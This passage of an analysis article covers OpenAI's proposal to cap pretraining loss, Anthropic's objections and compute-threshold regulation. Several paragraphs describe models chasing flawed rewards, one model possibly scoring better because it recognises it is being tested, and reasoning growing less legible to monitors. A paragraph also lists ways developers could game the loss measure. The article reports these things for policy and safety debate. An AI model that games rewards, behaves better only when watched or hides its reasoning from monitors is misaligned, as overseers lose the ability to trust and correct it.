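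Anthropic's loss on different text also fell faster in 2026, which makes it less likely that the faster decline is purely an artefact. As 机器之心 reports, Anthropic's loss fell from 0.279 in February 2025 to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, a drop of 0.029 in 14 months. An unreleased model from November reached 0.225, a drop of another 0.025 in seven months. The comparison makes the recent decline look somewhat faster because it ends with a model that Anthropic hasn't released, but the two companies' curves show the same trend.

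Anthropic's and OpenAI's absolute losses can't be compared because the companies use different test text. Anthropic's losses run from 0.313 for its first Claude to 0.225, and OpenAI's from about 0.99 to 0.732, but this difference doesn't show that Anthropic is ahead. If a common limit of 0.70 were applied to Anthropic's own numbers, it would have forbidden every model Anthropic has made.

Microsoft has shown that a fair comparison is possible. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's evaluation set and got a log-perplexity of 0.819, which Suleyman describes as close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Microsoft uses the same tokenizer as OpenAI, so the two numbers are comparable. But Suleyman calls Microsoft's access to the test text a special case. For an industry limit, someone would have to keep a test text that no developer has trained on and run every developer's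 model on it. Even then, a model trained mainly on code would reach the limit on a code test sooner than an equally capable model trained mainly on prose.

### Anthropic's reply

The proposal drew support from outside OpenAI within days. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric to track and limit in many possible schemes for slowing AI development, and she hoped other companies would publish theirs. Microsoft then published its own. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* asks whether rival laboratories and the developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further, would accept a shared cap. By early December people were also urging Google to publish its losses, but it doesn't seem to have done so.

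Anthropic's answer was the most detailed. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, was the first author of the 2020 paper that established scaling laws for language models. He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. He agrees with Pachocki that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems) without human oversight, but he sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss.

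The comparison between GPT-4.5 and o3 supports his objection that loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning. His other two objections are about how developers would behave once a limit existed.

Kaplan expects the measure to become less reliable once developers have a reason to keep it high. 机器之心 lists several ways a developer could raise the measured loss without weakening the finished model. It could change how it lowers the learning rate at the end of pretraining, add other training objectives, or let the format of its training data diverge from that of the test text. Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so the developer would give up almost nothing by doing this. But to lower its score on a general ability index, it would have to make its product worse or lie about the results.

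Outside auditors could catch some of this by inspecting the training plan, or by briefly continuing to pretrain a copy of the model to see whether its loss drops quickly. They would have a harder time with a developer that had honest technical reasons for choosing a different training objective, such as one that doesn't predict the next token.

Kaplan also argues that limiting only pretraining would push developers towards intensive reinforcement learning on smaller base models, which he considers more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and a flaw in one environment's rewards can teach a model to chase reward instead of doing what people want. Anthropic published an automated audit of four models, post-trained together, as evidence that stronger base models are easier to align. Lower scores in the audit mean less misaligned behaviour.

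| Model, from smallest base to largest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The trend is consistent but is based on four models from one company. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, so it may have scored better partly because it behaves better when observed. Kaplan acknowledges this and calls the evidence preliminary.

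OpenAI has the opposite worry, because it found that models can complete more tasks without written reasoning as their loss falls, which leaves less for a monitor to read. It also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat less legible. Kaplan concedes this and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request, but he argues that developers can also use stronger models as monitors. Neither company has shown which danger is greater, and a developer that does more pretraining and more reinforcement learning faces both.

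Anthropic proposes to keep loss as an early warning and add other measures. Developers would track general ability after post-training, test directly whether models can evade monitoring, and measure how much AI speeds up AI research. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies. After finishing a new frontier model, a developer would wait a number of days before using it for research on more capable AI, to leave time for tests.

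These measures cover reinforcement learning, but most of them require a finished model. A developer can use them to decide when to stop using a model or delay its successor, but not to predict whether a planned run will cross a limit. Pachocki's measure is available in time for that, but it misses much of what matters. Kaplan's ability index captures more, but it comes too late to prevent the run. A developer could try to combine the two by forecasting the index from the planned loss and the planned reinforcement learning, but this would again be a capability forecast, with the errors that Pachocki's proposal was meant to avoid.

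Anthropic has also slowed down without an agreed measure. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on alignment and the security of its weights.

### Limits on training computation

Regulators were using training computation as a proxy for capability long before anyone proposed using perplexity. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. 机器之心 notes that laws in California and New York use 10²⁶ operations to identify frontier models. Exceeding these thresholds creates duties for developers, but larger runs aren't forbidden. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, has drafted a treaty that would go further and cap the computation in a training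 run.

The main reason to cap an input such as computation is that it requires no forecasting. A developer knows before a training run starts how many operations it will take, and that number doesn't depend on the test text, the tokenizer or how hard testers tried to draw out the model's abilities. Training also needs large numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors can count more easily than they can judge a model's intelligence. Supporters of an international ban therefore consider a cap on computation easier to verify than any limit on what models can do.

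However, a limit on computation, like a loss limit, doesn't show which abilities it allows, and its meaning changes as methods improve. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, a regulator that wanted to hold ability constant would have to lower a ceiling of 10²⁵ to about 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two years. The regulator would still need a forecast, though of a different kind, because it would have to estimate the rate of improvement.

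Recent figures from Anthropic suggest that this problem is already serious. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far less. Some of these set new records for capability. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier indefinitely without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run, even if it put no limits on its research. It would still need enormous amounts of computation for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the legal threshold to 10²⁵.

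A limit on loss handles algorithmic progress better than a limit on computation, because loss falls when algorithms improve. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, made this argument for Pachocki's measure, saying that much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using computation more efficiently rather than using more of it. The advantage covers only improvements in pretraining, since a company that finds a better method of reinforcement learning can make its models more capable under either limit.

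One response would be to combine a minimum loss with a cap on computation for reinforcement learning. The cap would have to be very low, since DeepSeek's R1-Zero used less than 4 percent as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Kaplan warns that a company could also move ordinary next-token prediction into the stage after pretraining, so the rule would need to define each stage in a way that still applies when training methods change.

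A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) discusses SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Critics objected that as computation became cheaper, the bill would cover many models well behind the frontier, so legislators added a requirement that training cost at least $100 million. Taken together with McCandlish's figures, this means a threshold can miss a leading company's best models and still cover a less efficient company's ordinary ones.

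Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the rules to companies instead, such as those that spend more than a certain amount each year on AI research or computation. This would cover Anthropic however few operations it used in each run. But it determines only which companies have to follow the rules, and a cap on training would still need a measure and a limit for each model.
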